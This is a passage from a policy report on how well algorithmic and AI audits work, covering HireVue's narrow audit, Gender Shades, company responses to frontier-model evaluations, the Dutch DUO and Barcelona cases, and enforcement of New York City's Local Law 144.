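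Ghanem and Al-Bander emphasise that all these results follow from assumed values, so they are not measurements of real audits. The grades are also hard to compare, since a 2 for control may not be as good as a 2 for evidence. In practice, the scheme is useful mainly because it makes an auditor disclose which model she used and who could have changed the logs. A high grade would not show that the logs covered everything relevant or that she asked the right questions.

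### Audit washing and HireVue

Audit washing means using a weak or narrow audit to make a product look better than the audit justifies. The German Marshall Fund, a think tank, has warned that poor audits are at best meaningless and at worst deflect attention from harms or excuse them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by 'audit-washing' practices*.

HireVue sells software that assesses job applicants, and its customers have included Walmart and Goldman Sachs. About a year before the company published its audit, the privacy organisation EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. According to EPIC (2021), HireVue claimed to measure traits such as "cognitive ability" and "emotional intelligence" with tools that were unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

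HireVue hired the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), whose *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career and campus applicants. The auditors read documents and interviewed people inside and outside HireVue. Raji and colleagues call the audit highly limited because it reviewed the documentation for just one assessment and did not independently evaluate HireVue's data or models.

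In a press release on 12 January 2021, HireVue (2021) quoted ORCAA's conclusion that the company's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The quotation appears to cover every assessment HireVue sold. It does not address EPIC's other objections, including those about whether the software could measure the traits.

HireVue announced on the same day that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. Maurer (2021), in *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, reports that the company had dropped the feature in March 2020, after internal research. ORCAA's report is dated nine months later, so it is weak evidence about the product EPIC complained about. HireVue also controlled access to the report. ORCAA's website sent readers to HireVue for a copy, and critics objected that they had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to read it.

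HireVue's press release did disclose that ORCAA had audited an early-career assessment, which it called a "representative use case". But auditing one assessment cannot show that it represents the others. There is no evidence of how many employers misread the claim. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) used the case to ask whether audits reduce bias or are just good publicity.

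Narrow audits can be useful. Raji and colleagues recommend precise questions, such as whether an advertising system breaks a particular housing law, because "Is there bias?" is too vague to answer. But a narrow audit misleads when the company advertises the result without stating the audit's limits.

### Disclosing the terms

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that every report state six things:

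- who the auditors are;
- what they evaluated;
- how they did it;
- what access, time and computing power they had;
- who selected and paid them;
- who reviewed the work.

A card for HireVue's audit would have shown, next to the favourable conclusion, that the audit covered only one assessment, that it did not test the data or models, and that HireVue paid for it.

Current reports seldom include all of this. Staufer and colleagues read 20 evaluation reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025. Seven specified the auditors' access or other resources. Three covered selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, but mostly for the people hired for comparison with the model rather than for the auditors. None stated when its findings would become out of date. Of 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies, eight called for disclosure about auditors' selection and payment, and two for disclosure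 about their access.

Audit cards cost less than a new regulator, and a company could adopt them immediately. But they take time to fill in, and readers have few ways to check them. Disclosing a conflict of interest on a card also does not remove it. Raji and colleagues would go further by requiring a public register with at least a summary of every audit, so that a company could not hide a bad result or publish only the most favorable sentence.

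### Accreditation, assignment and pooled payment

Accreditation would give employers a way to tell competent auditors from incompetent ones. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed auditors and other specialists, accreditation was among the three least popular of 13 proposed measures, and a legal requirement for audits was the most popular. But Raji and colleagues found that every scheme in which companies choose and pay their own third-party auditors also requires accreditation.

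The evidence for formal qualifications is mixed. Several studies found that stricter licensing had no meaningful effect on the quality of accountants, and another found no meaningful effect on patients' dental health. The evidence for training is stronger. Food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent. Losing accreditation can also be a penalty, if someone is prepared to withdraw it. But the auditors in Gujarat had licences to lose and still invented readings, because the regulator did little to check them.

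Who sets the rules also matters. Manheim, Martin and colleagues argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (2025) that standards led by the AI industry lack credibility. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field shaped largely by traditional audit firms, standards bodies and venture capital. Rules written around large firms could exclude the journalists and campaigners who have exposed many failures, so Raji and colleagues want accreditation to be open to them.

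Accreditation leaves the company free to choose the most agreeable accredited auditor. Raji and colleagues therefore suggest that a regulator or accreditation body assign auditors, or that a central fund pay them. They also propose an oversight board that could discipline auditors and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls for frontier companies to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropic money is too unpredictable.

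Pooled payment weakens the link between a favourable report and the auditor's next fee, but does not remove it if the contributors run the fund, choose the auditors or can withdraw their money after a bad result. A compulsory levy with assigned auditors would be safer, and is closer to what worked in Gujarat. It would be hard to introduce quickly for frontier models because, according to Brundage and colleagues, there are only a small number of specialised private evaluators and a few government agencies. If only three teams can do a particular test and two have recently worked for the developer, random assignment offers little choice.

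### Protection for outside researchers

Researchers without a contract do not depend on the company for payment or permission to publish, but it may threaten them with legal action. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and Instagram threatened the German organisation AlgorithmWatch. Some researchers also fear the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that companies have invoked against automated collection of website data. A federal court ruled in 2020 that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate the act, but a journalist told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the threat still "hangs as a specter" over such work.

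Raji and colleagues propose limited legal protection for auditors, who would be bound by professional rules. An auditor who sold a company's data to a competitor would lose her credentials. Some laws and proposals reserve access for academics. Raji and colleagues consider this too narrow because academics may choose questions for their novelty. *Addressing the regulatory gap* describes audits by researchers and civil society as vital to oversight in the EU. Legal protection alone would not give these groups the internal data they lack, but an outside researcher could still send the hiring tool pairs of CVs and discover that it penalises employment gaps, which a paid auditor might never have been asked to test.

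Outsiders also need to know where to look. Raji and colleagues recommend a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, similar to those for drugs and aviation. Complaints about nursing homes have predicted the results of later inspections, but people in poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems with local services. A rejected job applicant may not know that software was involved. In the survey, the second most popular measure, after compulsory audits, was a law requiring organisations to tell people when automated systems make decisions about them.

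## Do organisations change their AI systems after an audit?

Four in five of the auditors in Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey had recommended changes that nobody made. But a survey cannot show whether the changes made after an audit would have happened anyway. Finding out requires retesting the system, which researchers have rarely done for voluntary and outside audits. The best-known exception is a retest of software that guesses whether a photograph shows a man or a woman.

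### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Until 2017, the photographs that computer scientists used to test face software mostly showed light-skinned people. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) therefore assembled pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, with a better balance of sex and skin colour. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) on these pictures.

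The products classified 88% to 94% of the faces correctly overall, but most of the errors were on photographs of darker-skinned women. IBM's product misclassified about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women and only one of the 385 lighter-skinned men. Poor photographs probably do not explain this, because the pattern was much the same among South African members, whose portraits were of consistent quality.

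The researchers sent the paper to the three companies in December 2017 without the companies' names, and published it with the names in February 2018. Security researchers similarly warn a software maker about a flaw before making it public.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the share of faces each product misclassified.

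| Company | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions of their systems within seven months. IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women fell by half, and the other two companies' rates for the same group fell by about 90%.

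The audit very likely contributed to these changes. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their new versions, and the largest improvements were for the group it had singled out. Being named is a much less certain explanation for why these companies did better in 2018 than Amazon and Kairos. Nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may have improved too. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% in 2017, it would have fallen by about 19 percentage points, as much as Microsoft's.

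The two groups also differed in how they were chosen. The first audit chose companies partly for their market share, while the follow-up added Amazon because police were using its face recognition software. The first audit also had some effect on Kairos, since its founder had responded to it publicly. If the publicity led Kairos to improve its product, the comparison understates the audit's effect.

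The follow-up test was also a check on the companies' own figures. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the photograph collection, but the follow-up test found a rate of 17.0%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%.

### What a lower error rate changes for people

Police use face recognition mainly to identify people, a different task from guessing their sex. In 2019 the US standards institute NIST tested 189 algorithms, including ones that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones. A company could therefore fix the fault Gender Shades found and still sell software more likely to mistake a black woman for somebody else.

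A classifier with no errors on this test would still sort everyone into two sexes, and Buolamwini and Gebru point out that this does not account for transgender people. The effort to improve accuracy also affected people's privacy, because IBM built its Diversity in Faces dataset from photographs on Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

In June 2020, during protests against racism in the United States, three companies made changes that affected people more directly. IBM withdrew from the face recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. Campaigners and politicians had cited Gender Shades in letters calling for restrictions, so it probably contributed to these decisions. But the protests were the more immediate cause, and nobody knows what the companies would have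 done without them.

### Findings about frontier models

Far more findings about frontier models are now available, but there is less evidence of what companies did in response. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public responses from companies and policymakers to evaluations by government institutes, academics and specialist organisations.

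| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response | 25 |
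| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 |

The researchers used the developers' own safety frameworks to decide what might count as a credible hazard, so the adverse findings relate to something the companies have said they care about. This makes the findings closer to audit findings than most evaluation results are. The researchers found no adequate public response to 86% of the significant-risk findings.

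A mitigation counted as a response only if it was specific, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Companies may therefore have acted on some of the 86% of findings recorded as having no response. For example, if a university team discovered that a chatbot gave dangerous instructions when users wrote in a rare language, and the developer fixed this without telling anyone, the fix would not count. An announcement of "improved safeguards" that did not mention the finding would not count either.

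Companies can have good reasons to say little about a fix. The details might help attackers, and a single update may respond to several outside reports and the company's own tests. Companies may also keep quiet because an admission could embarrass them or be used in a lawsuit. If they had fixed half of the 154 problems without saying so, the true share of findings with a response would be 57% instead of 14%. The study cannot show which figure is closer to the truth.

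After the Gender Shades audit, Face++ had the largest fall in errors for darker-skinned women, in percentage points, but it does not seem to have credited the audit in English. A study that looked only for responses attributed to the audit would probably count Face++ as having done nothing. It could also count a company's announcement of a fix as a change, even if nobody had repeated the test to see whether the fix worked.

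The 86% is still informative for someone deciding whether to trust a developer. A hospital that wants to use a model cannot rely on a repair it does not know about, and other developers cannot learn from it. The Belfer Center study provides good evidence that outsiders usually cannot find out whether a problem was fixed, even when the audit finding is public.

The researchers found that governments had made some use of 40 of the 211 adverse findings (about 19%) in policy, but only one case involved binding action. After comparing AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, they recommend formal arrangements for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. A modest start would be to require developers to reply in writing to every serious finding within a fixed time. Developers could say that they had fixed the problem, disputed it or accepted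 the risk, and could keep sensitive details confidential.

### Which audits lead to action?

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, compared many kinds of auditors by reviewing 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with examples from journalism, campaign groups, government, law firms, consultancies and companies' own reports. They defined impact broadly, counting even media coverage of an overlooked harm, but still found that the effects of academic audits were often unclear and that audits rarely led to changes such as a product recall or a new company policy.

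Journalists' investigations had the greatest impact. Some led to a settlement in which the US Justice Department required Facebook to stop using a targeting tool for housing advertisements. Another helped end the use of an algorithm for allocating donated livers that had favoured rich, urban patients. Campaign groups often won changes in court. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, obtained an order stopping cuts that an algorithm had made to the benefits of people with developmental disabilities in Idaho.

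These cases changed what happened to people, whereas many academic audits end with a published measurement. Among abstracts of academic audits of products, models or algorithms, about a third mentioned bias but only 14% mentioned accountability. Birhane and colleagues argue that audits are more effective when they name a target and make specific demands. They think an auditor's aims and communication matter more than whether the audit is internal or external, or happens before or after launch.

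This advice is sensible, but the ranking of auditors is less reliable. For audits outside universities, the review relied on prominent organisations and on what they or the press had published. Journalists and campaigners publicise their successes, while a consultancy's client may correct a fault under a confidentiality agreement. Like the Belfer Center's count, the review could therefore miss unpublicised fixes. It also cannot separate the effect of an audit from that of the lawsuit or settlement that followed.

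*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes the review more optimistically, as showing that audits outside universities often lead to significant sanctions and changes. Its example is the £12.7 million fine that Britain's data protection regulator imposed on TikTok for misusing children's data. A few such cases cannot show how often audits lead to sanctions. The regulator could also impose the fine itself, whereas a journalist or academic has to persuade someone else to act.

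### AstraZeneca's voluntary audit

Outsiders seldom see how a company prepares for a voluntary audit. Mökander and Floridi spent 12 months following AstraZeneca, joining its weekly meetings, reading working documents and interviewing 18 people. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate through the University of Oxford, which could have made the researchers reluctant to criticise it, but they report many difficulties.

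Some changes began before the auditors found anything. Because the audit was coming, managers discussed the company's AI principles with their teams, and business areas developed procedures to show that they followed the principles. One employee worried that preparing for the audit was distracting people from the reason for having principles.

AstraZeneca had trouble deciding which systems its principles covered. One manager objected, "We are not doing any AI projects", and said his team used only long-established statistical techniques. The company responded by listing examples instead of trying to define AI. The principles covered an automated test that helped assign patients to groups in a clinical trial, but not a routine statistical test during data analysis. AstraZeneca still had no complete inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business areas to choose projects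 for closer examination, and a business area could have hidden a problem by offering a safer project.

AstraZeneca's business areas worked largely independently. Researchers tended to think of risks to patients, while commercial staff thought of financial and contractual risks. AstraZeneca took over six months to write the principles and another year to introduce them across the company. Some employees still did not know about the detailed requirements when the audit took place.

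AstraZeneca required representative training data, but neither its staff nor the auditors could fully examine the data that outside suppliers had used. If a company applies strict rules only to the systems it builds itself, its teams have a reason to buy riskier ones from suppliers. Mökander and Floridi recommend adding ethical criteria to the existing purchasing process.

The audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one full-time employee, even though nobody tested an AI model. About four more employees had worked full-time on introducing the principles. A company with 76,000 staff can spare this much staff time, but it would be a serious burden for a small one.

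Mökander and Floridi set out to describe these difficulties and did not measure how the audit affected the behaviour of AI systems. The case shows that an audit can prompt a company to organise its responsibilities better, but it provides no evidence about whether patients were treated more fairly or safely as a result.

### The Dutch student-grant agency

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student-grant agency DUO used a simple formula to help find students who were receiving grants improperly. The formula gave higher risk scores to younger students, students in vocational education and those who lived near their parents. It disproportionately singled out students with a non-European migration background, even though it did not use ethnicity. This is indirect discrimination under European law. The agency scored over 350,000 students, and the problem went unnoticed for more than ten years.

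*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes two audits. In the first, the organisation Algorithm Audit compared students' risk scores with national statistics on where they and their families came from. That audit took place in 2023. In 2024 the education minister apologised on behalf of the government and announced a €61 million compensation plan.

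The second audit tested a way to find such disparities without data on ethnicity, which privacy law often prevents auditors from obtaining. A program repeatedly divided the students into clusters to find groups that the formula labelled high-risk especially often. It then used separate data to check whether the difference could be due to chance. The cluster with the highest rate contained more vocational students and more students who lived near their parents, which matched the groups the first audit had found to be at a disadvantage.

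This result is less impressive because the formula itself gave such students higher scores. Someone still had to know that these students were more likely to have a migration background, or look for data that would show it, so Holstege and colleagues present the method as a starting point for human experts. The method could at least have prompted the agency to ask which students lived near their parents and why.

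Compensation is a clearer change in people's treatment than a lower error rate on a set of photographs. But the audit may not have been the only cause, because the scandal was public and the government faced claims of illegal discrimination. Several of the researchers also work for the organisation that did the first audit. Correcting one formula did not solve the wider problem either. The chair of the Dutch data protection authority has warned that discriminatory rule-based algorithms are "around every corner" in government agencies.

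### Barcelona's employment agency

Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment agency, had a more complicated system. Its staff search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, and send shortlists to employers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) analysed about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each linking a candidate to a vacancy.

Overall, the system looked fair to women, who made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. It looked less fair when shortlisting rates were compared across different kinds of jobs.

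| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did worse in full-time and better-paid jobs. People aged 55 and over were missing from the records altogether, although they made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. They may not have registered, staff may have filtered them out, or someone may have removed them from the data.

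The records do not include candidates' qualifications or experience, and 24% lack information about gender, so the gaps do not prove that anyone discriminated. The records also cannot establish whether the platform, the staff or the employers were responsible for the gaps. TalentClue lets staff filter candidates by age and sex, but the agency kept no record of when they did so and had no access to the platform's matching rules.

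The difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%, probably because more people were competing for each job. The lower overall rate explains only part of the narrowing, because if the gap had shrunk in proportion, it would still have been about 3.3 points in 2022.

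Nobody has documented a deliberate intervention that could explain the rest of the change. An auditor who had reported the gap in 2018 and checked it again in 2022 might well have concluded that her audit had narrowed it.

Galdón-Clavell recommends that organisations record staff's search terms, monitor gaps continuously, and require vendors to provide the information needed for an audit. Her organisation, Eticas, sells audits and could benefit from more monitoring, but its case for better records does not depend on that. The paper reports no response from Barcelona Activa and no change to its system. The data ended about four years before publication, so some of the faults may no longer exist and new ones may have appeared.

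### Why the responses differed

The table compares the main cases. A measured change is a change in the figure the auditors studied, and a change in treatment is a change in what an organisation does to people.

| | Gender Shades | Frontier model findings | AstraZeneca | DUO | Barcelona Activa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | High, with companies named | Public reports, with varying attention | Low, with an internal audience | High, after a national scandal | A published research paper |
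| Legal exposure | Limited | One documented binding action | Low, since the audit went beyond the law | High, because of indirect discrimination | Equality law applies |
| Cost of the fix | Unknown, but it improved the product | Varies | Unknown | €61 million in planned compensation | Probably low for better records |
| Follow-up check | The same test a year later | Not required | No test of AI models | A second audit with another method | None reported |
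| Measured change | Large falls in error rates | Not measured | Not measured | None, as the formula was no longer in use | A narrower gender gap, for unknown reasons |
| Change in treatment | Uncertain | Unknown | Unknown | An apology and planned compensation | None reported |

The clearest known changes, at the facial analysis companies and in the Netherlands, came with publicity, partly because researchers are more likely to hear about a change when the case is already well known. AstraZeneca changed some of its procedures with little outside attention, and outsiders know this only because two researchers attended the meetings.

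Legal exposure does not seem to be enough to make organisations change their AI systems unless someone enforces the law. Both public agencies were subject to European equality law, but the Dutch government acted only after more than a decade, and there is no report of legal action over Barcelona's shortlists. Audits required by law have the same problem.

The face software companies also had an unusually strong commercial reason to fix the problem, because better performance for darker-skinned women reduced their products' overall errors and could be sold as an improvement. A frontier developer that adds a safeguard may instead make its model less useful or delay a release, much as cleaner production cost the factories in Gujarat money. Publicity alone may therefore have less effect on frontier developers.

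These cases differ in too many ways to show which factor mattered most. A stronger study would test, say, ten companies' products at the start, publish the results for five chosen at random, and retest all ten before publishing the rest. The Gender Shades follow-up had neither a starting figure for every company nor random selection. However, the other five companies' customers would not learn about the faults for several months. That delay might be acceptable for a photo booth, but hardly for software that police use to identify suspects.

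## What has happened where the law requires an AI audit?

New York City requires bias audits of certain hiring tools, and the European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. The EU AI Act also requires checks on high-risk AI systems, but the maker usually does them. The evidence is best for New York, where researchers have collected the published audits and state auditors have examined how the city enforces the law.

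### The duties in New York City

The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began to enforce it on 5 July 2023. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, describe it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or candidates for promotion has three main duties:

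- It must have an independent auditor examine the tool for bias before using it, and again every year.
- It must publish a summary on its website, including the impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.
- It must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

Violations carry fines of $500 to $1,500 a day.

These duties fall on the employer, although most employers rent their tools from vendors. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, the vendor is not responsible for the audit but may arrange one. The auditor must not have helped develop the tool, work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But auditors do not need the city's approval, and the employer or vendor can choose and pay them, much as Gujarat's factories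 chose and paid their auditors before the experiment there.

### Who decides whether a tool is covered?

The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including people.

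Whether an employer needs an audit depends on how it uses its hiring tool, and each employer judges this for itself without having to report its decision to anyone. Suppose two employers rent the same tool. The first needs an audit because it interviews the applicants with the highest scores and ignores everything else, while the second doesn't because it gives the score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight. Someone who applies to both gets the same score but is protected by the law only at the first.

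The law also leaves out tools that search CV databases or invite people to apply, because it covers only people who have applied for a particular job. An employer could therefore use a biased tool to decide whom to invite, then publish a good impact ratio for those who applied.

### Why no result counts as failing

Local Law 144 requires an audit but no particular result, and it does not require the employer to act on a bad one. The DCWP's rule includes a worked example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33, far below the 0.8 of the four-fifths rule. An employer with this result could publish it and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. The groups compared can also be small. The example includes only 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median.

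Other laws against discrimination still apply, but other bodies enforce them. The DCWP passes complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. An employer that publishes a low ratio therefore faces no penalty for it under Local Law 144, but may be providing evidence for a lawsuit under another law.

### How many employers published an audit?

In October and November 2023, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. They behaved like job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. The sample was mainly employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

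Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they cannot tell which of the other 95% or so are breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool does not count, might be waiting for an auditor, or might have an audit that it prefers to keep private. Some employers may have emailed their notices, which the students could not see because they did not apply for any jobs.

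The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. That employer changed its behaviour, but nobody knows whether applicants fared better without the software.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The tools may have been fair, but employers may also have kept poor results private. Groves and colleagues interviewed auditors for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024). According to Wright and colleagues, these auditors said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the results. One employer had published ratios below 0.8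 but, for unknown reasons, removed the report before the students began their search.

Wright and colleagues argue that an employer can save money by hiding a bad audit result. The highest fine for a single continuous violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and they expect a federal discrimination case to cost much more. But the one settlement they cite, over software that rejected older applicants, was for $365,000, which is less than a year of maximum fines. Their argument is stronger if it rests on the small chance of a fine, because an employer that expects no inspection has little reason to publish evidence against itself.

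### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer and found 116 audits in 44 reports from July 2023 to early November 2024. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, while an industry report found that over 98% of them use software to track applicants. Some of that software does not score or rank anyone, so the comparison exaggerates the shortfall, but the difference is very large.

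In this collection, 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. That figure can't be compared directly with the 2% in the earlier study, which is the approximate share of individual ratios that were that low. A full audit can include more than 20 ratios, one for each sex, each racial group and each combination. If each ratio had an independent 2% chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 20 ratios would have about a one in three chance of including at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). The later collection was also larger. All of its low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

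Missing data make even the good results uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed some applicants whose race or sex was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The city does not let auditors estimate the missing details. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

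About 16% of the audit reports used "test data" instead of data from real applicants. Auditors may do this when an employer has too little data of its own, and the DCWP sets no standard for test data. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores give every group roughly the same chance of being above the median, so the audit would look good however biased the real tool was. Other test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

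The real data in an audit can also come largely from other companies. An employer may rely on an audit that pools several employers' records if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Audit reports from JetBlue, Pfizer, Burlington and Citizens appeared to include some of the same results for HireVue's tools. Readers usually cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the report.

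The pooled records may also cover different kinds of jobs, and combining them can hide a disparity within each job. In this invented example, a tool screens applicants for two jobs.

| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cashier | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Manager | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

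An audit of the pooled data would show perfect equality, even though the tool favours black applicants for the lower-paid job and white applicants for the better-paid one. This is also a risk in practice. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of how hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

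Auditors calculated impact ratios differently because they had different interpretations of which groups could serve as the comparison. As a result, 54% of the audits included a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition. Auditors are also allowed to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids ratios based on very few people, but Wright and colleagues found that it removed a fifth of the ratios in their collection, mostly for indigenous groups.

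It was also hard to follow a tool over time. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but could locate 2024 successors for only 13 of them. Some employers or auditors had posted the new report at the same web address, which erased the old one.

Some auditors and vendors nevertheless drew broad conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when data on race or sex were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

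The auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed had serious difficulty getting the data they needed, and worried that the vagueness of Local Law 144 would let dishonest companies pick favourable figures. The law gives auditors no right of access. The employer that hires the auditor often cannot grant access either, because the vendor holds the training data and runs the software.

### How the city enforced the law

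The DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but applicants can complain only if they know that an employer used a tool without an audit or a notice. Applicants who receive no notice may not know that software was involved. The DCWP also asks for the tool's name and type, which a rejected applicant is unlikely to know.

In June 2025 the department's commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that her department had not received many complaints. She said that it had no special expertise in AI or discrimination, and that the previous city administration had given it no new resources to make up for this (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She described its approach as "education-first".

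In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the DCWP had enforced New York City's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The DCWP had found one case of non-compliance in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same material. The staff also called the city's 311 helpline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the DCWP.

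The percentage for calls may be rough. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post, reports 12 test calls, which would mean that nine were misdirected. The review of the 32 companies is more informative, because two teams reached very different results from the same documents. The 17 cases are only potential violations, but the DCWP had not followed its own procedures. It did not use its enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office about possible violations.

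The Comptroller's review also shows that some faults can be found from published documents alone. The review could not show how many other employers should have published an audit.

The DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints correctly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. Nobody can learn from a website whether a recruiter really gives a score no more weight than other information, but a demonstration could help settle it.

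The department also has a new head, Sam Levine, who formerly led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies in April to reassess how they comply with the law. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, published in October, reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) described the department's larger budget, additional staff and new research and analytics division, and told companies to list their automated hiring tools.

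These are forecasts by law firms and statements of intent by the city, not evidence of fines under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in June 2025. Law firms and audit firms also benefit when employers worry about enforcement. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, DCI Consulting also tells employers to prepare for stricter checks. DCI produced about a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The New York City Council has ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026).

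### Yearly audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 sets duties for online platforms and adds more for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These larger services must assess the risks they create, for example to children or elections, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. They must also keep a public archive of advertisements and let qualified researchers study certain data.

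Article 37 of the act requires platforms to pay for an independent audit of these duties every year. The platform chooses the auditor, but the act restricts what else the auditor may sell to it in the year before and the year after the audit, bans fees that depend on the result, and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with the same client. The platform must also answer the auditor's questions and give it access to relevant data and premises, rights that New York's auditors don't have.

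The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty and then gives an overall opinion.

| Opinion | Meaning |
|---|---|
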